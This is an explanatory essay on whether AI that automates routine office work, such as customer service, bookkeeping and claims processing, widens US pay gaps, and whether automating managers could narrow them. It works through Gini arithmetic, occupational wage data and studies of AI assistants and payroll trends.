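# Why AI Automation of Routine Office Work Could Widen Pay Gaps, and Why Automating Managers Could Narrow Them

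## The argument and how pay inequality is measured

Labour income inequality is how much people's earnings from work differ, excluding profits, interest and rent. It has grown in the United States over the past four decades, and many economists partly blame computers, which took over clerical tasks that middle-paid workers had done for a living. Since chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022, economists and policy bodies have asked whether artificial intelligence will repeat the pattern on a larger scale. Much of the concern is about routine cognitive work, which is mental work that follows set procedures, such as data entry, bookkeeping, claims processing and scripted customer service.

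The argument has four steps.

1. Routine office jobs pay wages near the middle of the range.
2. Employers use AI to do these jobs without people, rather than to help the people in them.
3. Most of those who lose such jobs end up in work that pays less.
4. Pay gaps therefore widen, because fewer people earn middling wages and more earn low ones, while the best-paid keep what they had.

By the same reasoning, if AI did the work of highly paid managers and they had to take ordinary jobs, pay gaps ought to narrow.

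The fourth step is largely arithmetic. The other three are factual claims, and any one of them could be wrong even if the other two are right. Call-centre work may already be badly paid. AI may make clerks faster without replacing them. Or the clerks who lose their jobs may find better ones, in which case the middle of the pay range would still empty, but the people who left it would be better paid.

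### Who has made the argument

Stanford economists Brynjolfsson and Unger (2023) described a "higher-inequality future" in *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine. Computers had already replaced some of "the middle tier of office workers" but not the chief executive or the janitor. In the higher-inequality future, AI does the same to a much wider set of jobs, including some that involve writing or talking to customers. This does not cause mass unemployment, because people who lose decent jobs become hospital orderlies, nannies and doormen. Those jobs survive because customers want a human being there and because the wages are too low to repay the cost of a machine. A small, skilled elite remains at the top. Brynjolfsson and Unger gave no probability for this outcome, but thought it the path of least resistance. They also described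 a lower-inequality future in which AI mainly helps the least experienced workers do better.

The worry that AI could widen pay gaps predates ChatGPT. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) raised the possibility that inequality could rise even if unemployment barely changed, with a few well-paid jobs in fields such as research and technology development and many low-income "last-mile" jobs.

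In *AI's impact on income inequality in the US*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, Sam Manning (2024), a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, named two main ways in which AI could widen gaps. It could raise the productivity of people who already earn a lot, and later move income from workers to the owners of capital. Manning raised the loss of middle-wage jobs further down, using the example of Klarna, a Swedish financial technology company that had reported that its AI system was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. If the least skilled agents across the economy lost their jobs in this way, Manning wrote, the country could return to "hollowing out middle-wage jobs". But customer service agents are a poor example of middle-wage workers, because the same commentary puts their income near the 20th percentile, which means that roughly four people in five earn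 more.

The argument also appeared in the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), to which 96 experts contributed under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report said that the automation of routine jobs had raised US wage inequality by displacing middle-wage workers (one estimate it cited attributes 50 to 70 percent of the increase to this), and that general-purpose AI could compete with workers "in a similar fashion". It also cited a simulation in which AI raises wage inequality between high- and low-income occupations by 10 percent within a decade in advanced economies. However, it cited other studies in which the least experienced workers gained most from AI tools, which could narrow pay gaps within an occupation, and it left open which effect would be larger. The passage and the Brookings commentary are hardly independent, because Manning belonged to the report's writing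 group and one of its senior advisers was Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist whose research underlies much of the case about past automation.

The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026 and omits the middle-wage passage without explanation. Its section on inequality covers a shift of earnings from workers to the owners of capital, and the gap between rich and poor countries. Its evidence on jobs is mixed. National studies from Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and total employment, while other studies found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. None of this refutes the argument about middle-wage work, but anyone citing the report for that argument has to use the 2025 edition.

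*Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, an IMF study by Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026), finds a different kind of squeeze on the middle. It uses millions of job advertisements to study places where employers ask for new skills, more than half of them in information technology. High-skilled workers gained, and so did low-skilled workers, because the high-skilled then spent more on services. Middle-skilled workers saw no significant gain. For AI skills alone, the study found no rise in total employment. In occupations highly exposed to AI but with little scope to benefit from it, employment after five years was 3.6 percent lower in regions with strong demand for AI skills than in other regions. Describing the wider pattern, IMF head Kristalina Georgieva said the total effect on employment was positive, but "because of the increase of low-paying jobs" (Business Today, 2026).

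Middle-paid work shrinks in both accounts, but they differ on what happens to low wages. Low wages tend to rise when well-paid people eat out more often and restaurants need more staff, but they tend to fall when former clerks apply for the same restaurant jobs. The IMF findings therefore support the claim that middle-paid work shrinks, but not everything the four-step argument depends on.

By mid-2026 the argument was widely repeated, though such repetition adds little evidence. Global Issues' *AI Will Destabilize Jobs, the Middle Class and the Welfare State* (2026) listed clerical work and customer service among the occupations long seen as central to middle-class stability. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts, one anonymous participant rated the vulnerability of routine cognitive and back-office workers to rising inequality as "very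 high".

### How automation acts on wages

Economists who study automation usually start from tasks rather than jobs. In his lecture slides, Autor (2024) defined a task as a "unit of work activity that produces output". A skill is a worker's expertise in performing tasks. Most jobs combine several tasks. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) used the smartphone as an example. Somebody or something has to design it, make the chip and the screen, assemble the parts, keep the stock records, do the back-office work, and advertise and sell the phone. Firms give each task to whichever workers or machines can do it at the lowest cost. Automation happens when a machine becomes the cheaper choice for a task that people used to do.

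Suppose an insurer hands its claims processing to an AI system. Demand for claims clerks drops, which is the displacement effect. The system also makes insurance cheaper to produce, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines still cannot do. Economists call this the productivity effect, and it helps all workers, including the former clerks. The clerks look for other jobs, and by accepting lower pay they hold down the wages of existing receptionists and shop assistants, which is the ripple effect. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, this effect spreads because employers move borderline tasks to a group whose relative wage has fallen, which puts pressure on the wages of the groups that lose those tasks. How far it spreads depends on how easily one group can do another's work.

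Restrepo (2023) explains in *Automation*, a review of the field, that displaced workers can end up with lower real wages when they cannot move into tasks that people still do and the productivity gains are modest. A machine that does a task only slightly more cheaply than people can displace as many workers as one that does it far more cheaply, but it raises productivity much less. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies with such small gains "so-so". A customer service bot that saves its owner a few percent would be an example.

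New tasks in which people have an advantage over machines can offset the loss by restoring demand for labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, called this the reinstatement effect. They attributed the slow growth of US employment over the preceding three decades partly to faster displacement and partly to weaker reinstatement.

The displacement and ripple effects matter most for pay gaps. A productivity effect that raised every wage by 5 percent would not change the ratios between wages.

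This mechanism is not limited to the middle of the pay range. Restrepo points out that spinning and weaving machines took tasks from skilled artisans during the Industrial Revolution, whereas robots and software have recently taken them from workers in middle-paid jobs. In each case, demand for the group that lost tasks fell relative to demand for other groups. The claim that automating managers could narrow pay gaps extrapolates from this pattern, since Restrepo's examples are artisans, factory workers and clerks. Manning makes a similar argument, that AI makes the human skills it matches less scarce and so should shrink the premium employers pay for them, but expects the benefit to go to capital rather than to other workers.

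### Two ways to measure a pay gap

The Gini coefficient puts the whole distribution into one number, from 0 when everyone earns the same to 1 when one person earns everything. To compute it, take every possible pair of workers, add up the differences in their pay, and divide:

G = (sum of pay differences over all pairs) ÷ (number of workers × total pay)

A single number cannot show where in the distribution a pay gap has opened, so labour economists also measure the upper and lower halves separately. With workers ranked from lowest to highest paid, the upper-half gap compares pay at the 90th percentile with pay at the median (the 50th percentile), and the lower-half gap compares the median with the 10th percentile. Both are easiest to read as ratios. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026) puts median pay for full-time US workers at $1,251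 a week in the second quarter of 2026. FRED's series *Employed full time* puts the 90th percentile at $2,924, which makes the upper-half ratio about 2.3.

Pay inequality needs to be measured in both the upper and lower halves of the pay distribution, because the two gaps can move differently for a long time. Autor, Katz and Kearney found in *The Polarization of the U.S. Labor Market* that the upper-half gap had widened steadily since 1980, while the lower-half gap grew fast until 1987 and then stopped growing or, on some measures, shrank.

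### Ten workers

An invented workforce of ten people illustrates the argument. Three shop and cleaning staff earn 20 each, five office workers earn 40, and two managers earn 100. Total pay is 460, the differences over all 45 pairs add up to 1,380, and the Gini is 1,380 ÷ (10 × 460), or 0.300. With so few people, each percentile in the table falls between two workers and is set at the midpoint of their pay. The median is halfway between the pay of the fifth and sixth workers, and the 90th percentile is halfway between that of the ninth and tenth.

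| What happens | Who earns what | Gini | 90th percentile ÷ median | Median ÷ 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | three on 20, five on 40, two on 100 | 0.300 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Two office workers fall to 20 | five on 20, three on 40, two on 100 | 0.348 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| They also push the lowest wage down to 18 | five on 18, three on 40, two on 100 | 0.368 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| From the start again: one manager falls to 40 | three on 20, six on 40, one on 100 | 0.240 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
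| From the start again: two office workers rise to 100 | three on 20, three on 40, four on 100 | 0.321 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

When two office workers drop into low-paid jobs, the Gini rises, as the argument predicts, but the two half-gaps move in opposite directions. The median falls from 40 to 30, so the gap between the top and the median widens, while the ratio of the median to the bottom shrinks from 2 to 1.5. On the lower-half measure alone, the workforce has become more equal, although no low-paid worker has gained anything. If a study finds that the lower-half gap narrowed after a wave of office automation, the cause may be office workers dropping into low-paid jobs, as the argument describes.

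The ripple effect then raises the Gini from 0.348 to 0.368. In the IMF's account, low wages rise instead, because richer customers spend more on services. With five people at the bottom, the lowest wage would have to rise from 20 to 25, a large raise of 25%, to bring the Gini back to 0.300. Any smaller raise would leave the workforce more unequal than it was originally.

In the last row of the table, two office workers move up and nobody's pay falls, yet the Gini rises to 0.321, while both half-gap ratios do not change. The Gini can therefore rise whether clerks become cleaners or managers. This makes job polarization, in which employment grows at the top and bottom of the pay range while the middle shrinks, a poor guide to whether workers are worse off.

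Both moves raise the Gini because the effect of a pay change depends on the worker's rank. If the worker in place *i* of *n*, counting from the lowest paid, gets one more unit of pay, the sum of differences grows by 2*i* − *n* − 1, because that worker pulls further ahead of everyone below and closes in on everyone above. The bottom of the fraction grows by *n*, so the Gini rises if (2*i* − *n* − 1) ÷ *n* is larger than the Gini itself. In a large workforce with a Gini of G, the dividing line is at the rank (1 + G) ÷ 2, which is the 65th percentile when the Gini is 0.30 and the 70th when it is 0.40. A small pay cut widens inequality if the worker is below that line and narrows it if the worker is above. Among the ten workers, the line is at seventh place, in the middle of the office workers, so a move up or down from there raises the Gini.

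This loosens the requirement that routine office jobs be middle-paid. If customer service agents are really paid near the 20th percentile, cutting their pay still raises the Gini. Their pay has less room to fall, though, and the cut would widen the pay gap in the lower half of the distribution, whereas that gap narrows when middle-paid clerks fall to the bottom.

Managers are above the line, so the Gini drops to 0.240 when one of them takes an office job at 40. It would still drop, though only to 0.268, if that manager's pay fell to 20. The move to the office job also cuts total pay from 460 to 400. The missing 60 could go to customers through lower prices, or it could become profit. If it becomes profit, most of it probably goes to people who are already well off, since a tenth of earners typically receive the majority of capital income, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.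 Earnings from work would then be more equal, but incomes as a whole might not be.

The table also assumes that everyone finds another job. If the two office workers found none, a Gini that covers only people in work would be 0.336, a smaller rise than if they had become cleaners. Counting them with zero earnings gives 0.468. The official US figures for full-time weekly pay cover only people with full-time jobs, so they leave out a clerk who loses one and never finds another.

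## Are customer service and back-office jobs middle-paid?

In the ten-worker example, office workers earn the median wage by assumption, but real office pay varies more. US bookkeeping clerks earn almost exactly the median, while customer service representatives earn about 12 percent less and executive secretaries about 50 percent more. The practice of calling all such work middle-paid came from research on what computers could do.

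### Why economists put clerical work in the middle

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if nobody understood its rules well enough to write them in code. They also separated cognitive tasks from manual ones, which gives four kinds of task.

A task is routine if someone can write down the rules for doing it, even if people find it hard. Most adults can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled cheque, but in 2003 nobody could write down the rules for either, so both counted as non-routine. Keeping accounts takes more training, yet computers had been taking over bookkeepers' calculations for three decades. The table lists typical jobs of each kind and the pay that later researchers associated with them.

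| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Bookkeepers, secretaries, data entry keyers (middle-paid) | Managers, doctors (well paid) |
| Manual | Machine operators (middle-paid) | Cleaners, child care workers, home health aides (low-paid) |

The 2003 definitions are not based on pay. Jaimovich and Siu (2017), in *How automation and other forms of IT affect the middle class*, trace the pay labels to Autor, Katz and Kearney, who ranked occupations by their median hourly wage in the 1980 census and found that low-paid and high-paid occupations had gained employment share since 1990, while middle-paid ones had lost it. Routine jobs tended to be middle-paid.

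That wage ranking is more than four decades old, and the relative pay of routine work has fallen since. Jaimovich and Siu cite research by the economist Matias Cortes, who found that the wage premium of routine occupations over non-routine manual ones fell by 17 percent between 1976 and 2007. Routine occupations are also a broad category, still making up 40 percent of US employment in 2017. A group that large can be middle-paid on average even if many people in it are not.

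Customer service only partly fits the routine category. Reading out an account balance is routine, but Autor and colleagues counted complex communication as non-routine, and noted that the speech recognition software of the time could handle only rudimentary conversation. Modern chatbots can hold a conversation without a programmer writing rules for it, and AI can now do some of the tasks in jobs at every pay level. Knowing that a job is routine is therefore less useful for predicting its future than it was in 2003, and it never reliably indicated the job's pay.

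### What the jobs pay

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives wages for about 830 US occupations in May 2025. It covers full-time and part-time employees but not the self-employed.

The release does not rank occupations against the whole workforce, so the pay ranks in the next table are estimates, rounded to the nearest five. They assume that a tenth of workers earn less than 60 percent of the median hourly wage, a quarter earn less than 75 percent, and three quarters earn less than 160 percent, which is close to the US pattern of recent years. The last column shows how much a worker earning the median wage in each job would lose by moving to a retail sales job at the median wage for that work. Retail is only a benchmark, since displaced workers may take other jobs.

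| Occupation | Median hourly wage | Estimated pay rank (percentile) | Pay cut on moving to retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive secretaries | $36.82 | 70th | 54% |
| Supervisors of office staff | $33.41 | 65th | 49% |
| All workers | $24.51 | 50th | 30% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | $24.36 | 50th | 30% |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | $23.67 | 45th | 28% |
| Customer service representatives | $21.53 | 40th | 21% |
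| Data entry keyers | $19.88 | 30th | 14% |
| Receptionists | $18.27 | 25th | 6% |
| Retail sales workers | $17.10 | 20th | – |
| Fast food and counter workers | $15.46 (mean) | 10th to 15th | – |

The hourly retail wage is an annual figure of $35,560 divided by 2,080 hours, the Bureau's standard working year. The fast food wage is an annual mean of $32,150 divided by the same number of hours. Care work is the other large low-paid alternative. Home health and personal care aides are the largest occupation in the country, with 4.3 million workers, and on average they earn more than fast food workers but less than customer service representatives.

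Bookkeeping clerks are the best example of a middle-paid office job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* puts their median pay at $50,670 a year, only $310 below the median for all workers. But there are 1.4 million of them, compared with 2.6 million customer service representatives and 2.5 million general office clerks, whose median is $21.64 an hour. US office and administrative jobs employ 17.8 million people, or about one employee in nine, and their median of $22.81 an hour is a little below the 45th percentile, so the group is more accurately described as lower-middle-paid than middle-paid.

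"Claims processing" covers two jobs with very different pay. The clerks who handle the paperwork earn a median of $23.67 an hour, while the adjusters, examiners and investigators who decide what an insurer should pay earn $37.50. If AI takes over only the paperwork, the people who lose their jobs will be earning just below the middle of the pay range, but if it also takes over the decisions, many will be earning well above the middle.

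A company that replaces a whole call centre with AI also no longer needs the team leaders, who have much more pay to lose than the agents. The official figure of $33.41 is only a guide to what they earn, because it covers supervisors of every kind of office worker.

### The dispute over "middle"

Manning put customer service agents near the 20th percentile of pay, but their official median pay is closer to the 40th. A worker at the 20th percentile would earn about as much as a typical retail sales worker.

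Some agents do earn that little. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* puts the median wage at $17.68 an hour in business support services, which includes contract call centres, and $17.96 in retail, compared with $22.47 in insurance and $23.41 in wholesale trade. Business support and retail employ 23 percent of all customer service representatives. Manning's figure fits that group but is too low for the rest. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages* shows that a quarter of representatives earn more than $51,780 a year, slightly above the median for all US workers.

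Counting occupations instead of workers also gives a figure close to Manning's. WageDex, a website that reworks the official data, places customer service in the "top 81%" of 825 occupations by median pay, so about 19 percent of occupations pay less. Many of the higher-paying occupations are small, but the list gives 52,000 nurse anesthetists the same weight as 3.9 million fast food and counter workers. As a result, the middle occupation pays $61,390 a year by WageDex's calculation, while the middle worker earns $50,980. Even bookkeeping is well below the middle of this list.

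A customer service representative's pay rank also depends on which workers are included in the comparison. It is lower among full-time workers, whose median pay is $1,251 a week, or about $65,000 a year, than in a workforce that includes part-time shop and restaurant staff.

"Middle" can also describe education. Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, note that economists had usually measured an occupation's skill demands by its workers' average schooling. Middle-skill jobs need more than basic schooling but less than a bachelor's degree. Bookkeeping fits, since new clerks typically have some college education but no degree. Customer service is at the lower edge, typically requiring a high school diploma and two to four weeks of training, while retail sales requires no formal qualification.

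A customer service representative can therefore be near the 40th percentile of workers, near the 19th percentile of occupations, and still hold what many economists would call a middle-skill job. The ranking of workers is the right one for studying pay gaps, because the Gini coefficient and the two half-gaps are all calculated from individual workers' earnings. Manning's figure is too low by that ranking, but "middle-wage" still somewhat overstates what customer service pays.

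Occupations' pay rankings also change over time. Pay for routine work as a whole may have fallen relative to pay for low-paid service work before 2007, but customer service pay has recently grown slightly faster than pay in most other occupations. Median pay in customer service rose by 29.0 percent between May 2019 and May 2025, before adjusting for inflation, compared with 24.5 percent for the median occupation, according to WageDex.

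### Who holds these jobs

Most clerical workers are women. Data USA's *Bookkeeping, accounting, & auditing clerks* shows women held 86.5 percent of US bookkeeping jobs in 2024. When routine office work declined in earlier decades, most of the loss fell on young and prime-aged women with a high school diploma and perhaps some further training, according to Jaimovich and Siu. The loss of routine manual jobs, such as operating machines, fell hardest on men with no more than a high school diploma.

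A pay cut has the same effect on the Gini coefficient whether the worker is a man or a woman. But AI that removed bookkeeping jobs and left manual jobs that pay the same would also tend to widen the pay gap between women and men.

Education affects how easily these workers can move into better-paid jobs. Accountants and auditors earn a median of $83,680 a year, and some bookkeeping clerks become accountants, but the job usually requires a bachelor's degree. Insurance sales agents earn $62,280 and typically need only a high school diploma. A former customer service representative could apply for some better-paid jobs without going back to college, though meeting the education requirement doesn't guarantee being hired.

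### What changes if the jobs are below the median

Bookkeepers, claims clerks, customer service representatives and data entry keyers all earn well below the 65th to 70th percentile, and a small pay cut for anyone below that line raises the Gini. Executive secretaries are close to the line, so a small cut in their pay would hardly change the Gini. A fall to retail pay would raise it, because almost all of that fall would happen below the line.

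A move to retail raises inequality less when the worker starts on lower pay. A bookkeeper on the median wage who moves to a median retail job loses $7.26 an hour, while a customer service representative loses $4.43. The formula from the previous section gives each lost dollar more weight the lower the worker ranks, which offsets part of this difference. With the estimated pay ranks and a Gini of 0.40, the bookkeeper's move raises the Gini about 1.4 times as much as the representative's. But there are almost twice as many representatives, so if everyone in both occupations made the same move, the representatives' moves would raise inequality more in total.

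An agent in a contract call centre who moves to retail takes a pay cut of only 3 percent. The four-step argument barely applies to this agent, whose pay is already near the bottom of the range and cannot fall much further while they are in work. They stand to lose far more from unemployment or shorter hours than from a lower hourly wage.

The two half-gaps can miss pay cuts in this part of the range. When a representative drops from the 40th percentile to the 20th, nobody crosses the median or the 10th percentile, so the ratio between pay at those two points stays the same even though people in the lower half are earning less. The ratio rises only if some displaced workers land below the 10th percentile or push down the wages of people already there. This downward pressure on other people's wages is the ripple effect, and it matters more when displaced workers start out low, because they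 then compete with some of the worst-paid workers in the country.

Most customer service representatives already earn less than the median, so cutting their pay does not move the median and changes the gap between the median and the top very little. But about half of bookkeepers earn more than the median, and if their pay fell below it, the median would drop and that gap could widen. The claim that AI will hollow out the middle therefore depends more on bookkeepers, claims staff and secretaries than on call-centre agents, even though call centres are the best-known examples.

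If most of the jobs at risk pay below the median, AI would mainly make low-paid people poorer. One would expect the same from McKinsey's estimate that most declining employment is in the bottom two fifths of the pay range.

### Other countries

How far a displaced clerk's pay can fall also depends on the minimum wage. In the United Kingdom, official statisticians count a job as low-paid if it pays less than two thirds of the median. bbc.bm reported that only 2.5 percent of jobs fell below that line in April 2025, a record low, after a rise in the minimum wage that also lifted pay in care and leisure work.

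In the United States, two thirds of the median wage is $16.34 an hour. According to the estimates used in the wage table, about one worker in six earns less than that, and so does the average fast food worker. A British clerk on the median wage who changes jobs will very rarely lose more than a third of their hourly pay, because so few British jobs pay that little. Such low-paid jobs are more common in the United States, so an American clerk on the median wage has a greater risk of losing that much.

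The minimum wage also limits the ripple effect. Former clerks cannot undercut shop assistants who already earn the legal minimum, but they can still compete with them for vacancies and hours. So in Britain, more of the harm from office automation may come through lost work and less through lower wages.

Call-centre agents can rank higher in the pay distribution in countries that sell their services abroad. Many American and British companies use call centres in the Philippines and India, where good spoken English is a scarcer skill and agents tend to earn well above the typical local wage. For a Gini of 0.40, the dividing line is the 70th percentile of earnings. If AI replaced an agent in Manila who earned more than that, and the agent found a job that paid slightly less, the Gini for Philippine earnings would fall, just as it does when a manager takes a small pay cut. The agent would still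 be worse off, and the gap between Philippine and American earnings would be wider. The US Gini would not change directly, because it doesn't include the agent's pay.

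## Does AI remove these jobs or help the people in them?

The four-step argument assumes that employers use AI to replace office workers. In the best-known study of AI in customer service, by economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, a software company used it to help its support agents instead. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered customers' questions by chat. From late 2020 the company gave them an assistant that ran on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore. Some agents got it months before others, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet.

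*What is really happening to jobs*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that the assistant raised productivity by 15 percent on average. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 30 percent more issues per hour. The most skilled agents got no faster, and the quality of their replies fell slightly. The assistant had learned from past conversations which replies worked, so it mostly gave novices knowledge the best agents already had.

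These results come from a time when AI could draft a reply but companies did not let it run the whole conversation. Even then, a tool that helped agents could also replace some of them. If each agent resolves 15 percent more issues per hour, the company can handle the same number of issues with 13 percent fewer agents.

Some of the gains that novices make with AI may also have little to do with their skill. In *AI and jobs*, a review by researchers at the International Labour Organization and three universities, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) note that some workers in controlled experiments submit the AI's output unchanged. They regard this "passive pasting" as closer to automation than to learning. An employer could easily do without a novice who only passes on what the AI produces.

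### Why narrower gaps within a job say little about pay gaps

People often cite experiments like this one as evidence that AI will reduce inequality. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten of them. In seven, including the customer support study, AI narrowed the gap in output between stronger and weaker workers in the same job. In the other three, on investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating, it widened the gap.

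Benzell and Myers argue that such a result can reverse as the technology improves. In the simplest version of their model, a job has two tasks and a worker's output is the square root of one skill multiplied by the other. Workers hand a task to AI only if the AI is better at it than they are.

Suppose the tasks are finding answers and calming customers. A strong agent has a skill of 4 at both, and a weak agent has a skill of 1. AI then learns to find answers.

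| AI's skill at finding answers | Weak agent's output | Strong agent's output | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

At first only the weak agent gains, because the AI is not yet better than the strong agent. Once the AI is better than both, both use it, and the strong agent gains more because they are better with customers. The gap in output then grows larger than it was at the start.

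Economists usually measure pay gaps as ratios, and here the ratio between the two stays at 2. But the ratio can also rise again if doing one task badly spoils the other. If we use the harmonic mean of the two skills instead of the square root, the ratio falls from 4 to 2.5 and then climbs back to 3.4. If the agent with the higher output is the worse of the two at finding answers, that agent gains first and the gap widens from the start.

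These experiments keep the job and the workforce fixed, which is a larger problem for the argument about pay. They compare agents with each other, not with supervisors or shop assistants. Suppose one agent earns $18 an hour and another $25, and AI makes them so alike at the job that both end up earning $21.50. Their average pay is still $11.91 below that of a supervisor earning $33.41. If the company then found that it needed only one of the agents, the experiment would not measure that either.

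### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Whether AI raises or lowers pay in an occupation may depend on which tasks it takes over. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks that need different levels of expertise. When machines take over the easier tasks, the remaining work is harder and fewer people are qualified to do it, so wages rise and employment falls. When machines take over the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so wages fall and employment grows.

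The main example in *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) is two kinds of clerk whose work computers transformed over about forty years. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 percent while their employment fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 percent while their employment grew by 175 percent. Computers took over the adding and copying in accounting, leaving people the problems that needed judgement. Inventory clerks lost the record-keeping, which had been the skilled part of their job, and kept the shelving.

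According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Autor and Thompson tested the idea across the economy by tracking which tasks each occupation had lost and gained. They compared job descriptions in a 1977 government dictionary of occupations with those in the 2018 edition of O*NET, the US occupational database. They found that changes in the expertise an occupation required strongly predicted changes in its wages.

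The accounting clerks are an awkward case for the four-step argument because AI could both help and hurt them. Almost a third of the jobs disappeared while average pay rose 39 percent, so total pay in the occupation fell by only about 5 percent (0.68 × 1.39 ≈ 0.95). A typical clerk did not necessarily get a 39 percent raise, because the later average covers a more specialised group and excludes anyone who had to leave.

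In customer service, the effect on jobs and pay depends on what the AI does. If a chatbot handles account balances and forgotten passwords, people are left with the disputes and complaints, and Autor and Thompson's theory predicts fewer agents on better pay. An assistant that supplies product knowledge lets beginners do work that used to take experience. The theory predicts that this simplification, in which AI lowers the skill a task requires, will lead to lower pay and more agents. The assistant in the call-centre study worked this way. It made novices more productive, but it also made experienced agents' knowledge less scarce, which could eventually reduce what employers will pay for it.

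### Office jobs that change without disappearing

Two clerks with the same job title can fare very differently if they are good at different parts of the job. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, built a model to estimate the size of this difference. They sorted about 19,000 task descriptions into 38 types and used a language model to estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on each type. A single type of task takes up more than half the time in only 2 percent of occupations.

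AI that automates one task will therefore rarely remove a whole job. In the model, the other tasks expand in proportion to fill the time. If a clerk spent half the week on records, a quarter on customers and a quarter on coordinating colleagues, and AI took over the records, the clerk would spend half the week on customers and half on coordinating colleagues.

The model also requires estimates of how good people are at each task, which no survey records directly. Freund and Mann infer this from wages and job choices in a survey that has followed the same group of Americans since 1979. Suppose software engineers only write code, while economists write both code and prose. If someone has worked as both, their pay as an engineer shows how well they code. Once that is known, their pay as an economist shows how well they write.

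When language models automate information processing, the clerks who were best at it lose the most, leaving for their next-best occupation and taking large pay cuts. Clerks who are better with customers or at coordinating work stay and earn more. The people who gain the most are those who had avoided office work because they were poor at processing information, and can now do it. Average pay in the most exposed occupations rises, mainly because different people are doing the work.

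On this account, clerks can move down the pay range even if no employer eliminates a job. That supports the four-step argument, but these are projections, and they leave out two things that could change them. The model holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so in the model, clerks who move into customer work do not lower its price. It also assumes that AI takes over information processing while people keep customer contact, but companies are now using chatbots for customer contact as well.

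### Fewer hires rather than more layoffs

The most detailed US evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026, at a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much language models could help with or take over their tasks, and divided them into five groups. The most exposed fifth includes customer service representatives, general office clerks, bookkeeping clerks, receptionists and insurance claims clerks. It also includes software developers and chief executives, so the results for this group cover more than clerks.

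There is no sign of mass job loss. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth.

Young workers fared much worse. Among those aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed groups. Older workers show no comparable gap. Customer service is one of the clearest cases, according to SIEPR, with employment falling among young representatives but holding steady or growing among older ones.

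The difference between the most and least exposed occupations came from hiring, not from young workers losing jobs faster. Young workers left their employers less often than before, and this drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. SIEPR notes that human resources executives describe something similar, with companies merging roles and avoiding new hires where AI can do many of the tasks.

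A company can shrink an office quickly without layoffs by not replacing people who leave. If a call centre loses a third of its agents each year and hires no one, fewer than half are left after two years.

The four-step argument describes a clerk who loses a job and takes a worse one, but the payroll evidence is mostly about people in their early twenties who would have become clerks and were never hired. This change does not show up in counts of layoffs, though it may affect the spread of pay in much the same way in the end. A young person who works in a shop instead of in customer service adds one worker to the bottom of the pay range and removes one from nearer the middle, just as a laid-off agent who took the shop job would. However, the change can happen no faster than existing staff leave, and experienced clerks keep their pay in the meantime.

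### How much of this is AI, and how much of it concerns clerks

The decline in the payroll study seems to reach ordinary office jobs, not only technology firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find it when they leave out computer occupations. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a college degree, which probably include much clerical work, the gap extends to workers as old as 30. The researchers suggest that experience may protect workers without degrees less than it protects graduates.

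The study also suggests that remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some economists think companies became less willing to hire beginners once staff worked from home, where it is harder to train them. But young people's employment also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as those of bank tellers, receptionists, and office and bookkeeping clerks.

The effect on jobs also seems to depend on how people use AI. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes data on whether people hand Claude whole tasks or work through them with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common. More collaborative use was not linked to lower growth in this age group, and it was linked to slightly faster growth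 among workers in their forties. In the more recent data, customer service is among the occupations where people most often hand tasks over.

This evidence does not prove that AI was the cause, and the researchers do not claim it does. The shortfall for young workers in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed, was about 18 percentage points, but only 9 when they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates. Job prospects for young graduates may have worsened for reasons other than AI. But education could also be part of how AI affects jobs, since language models are good at what people learn from textbooks.

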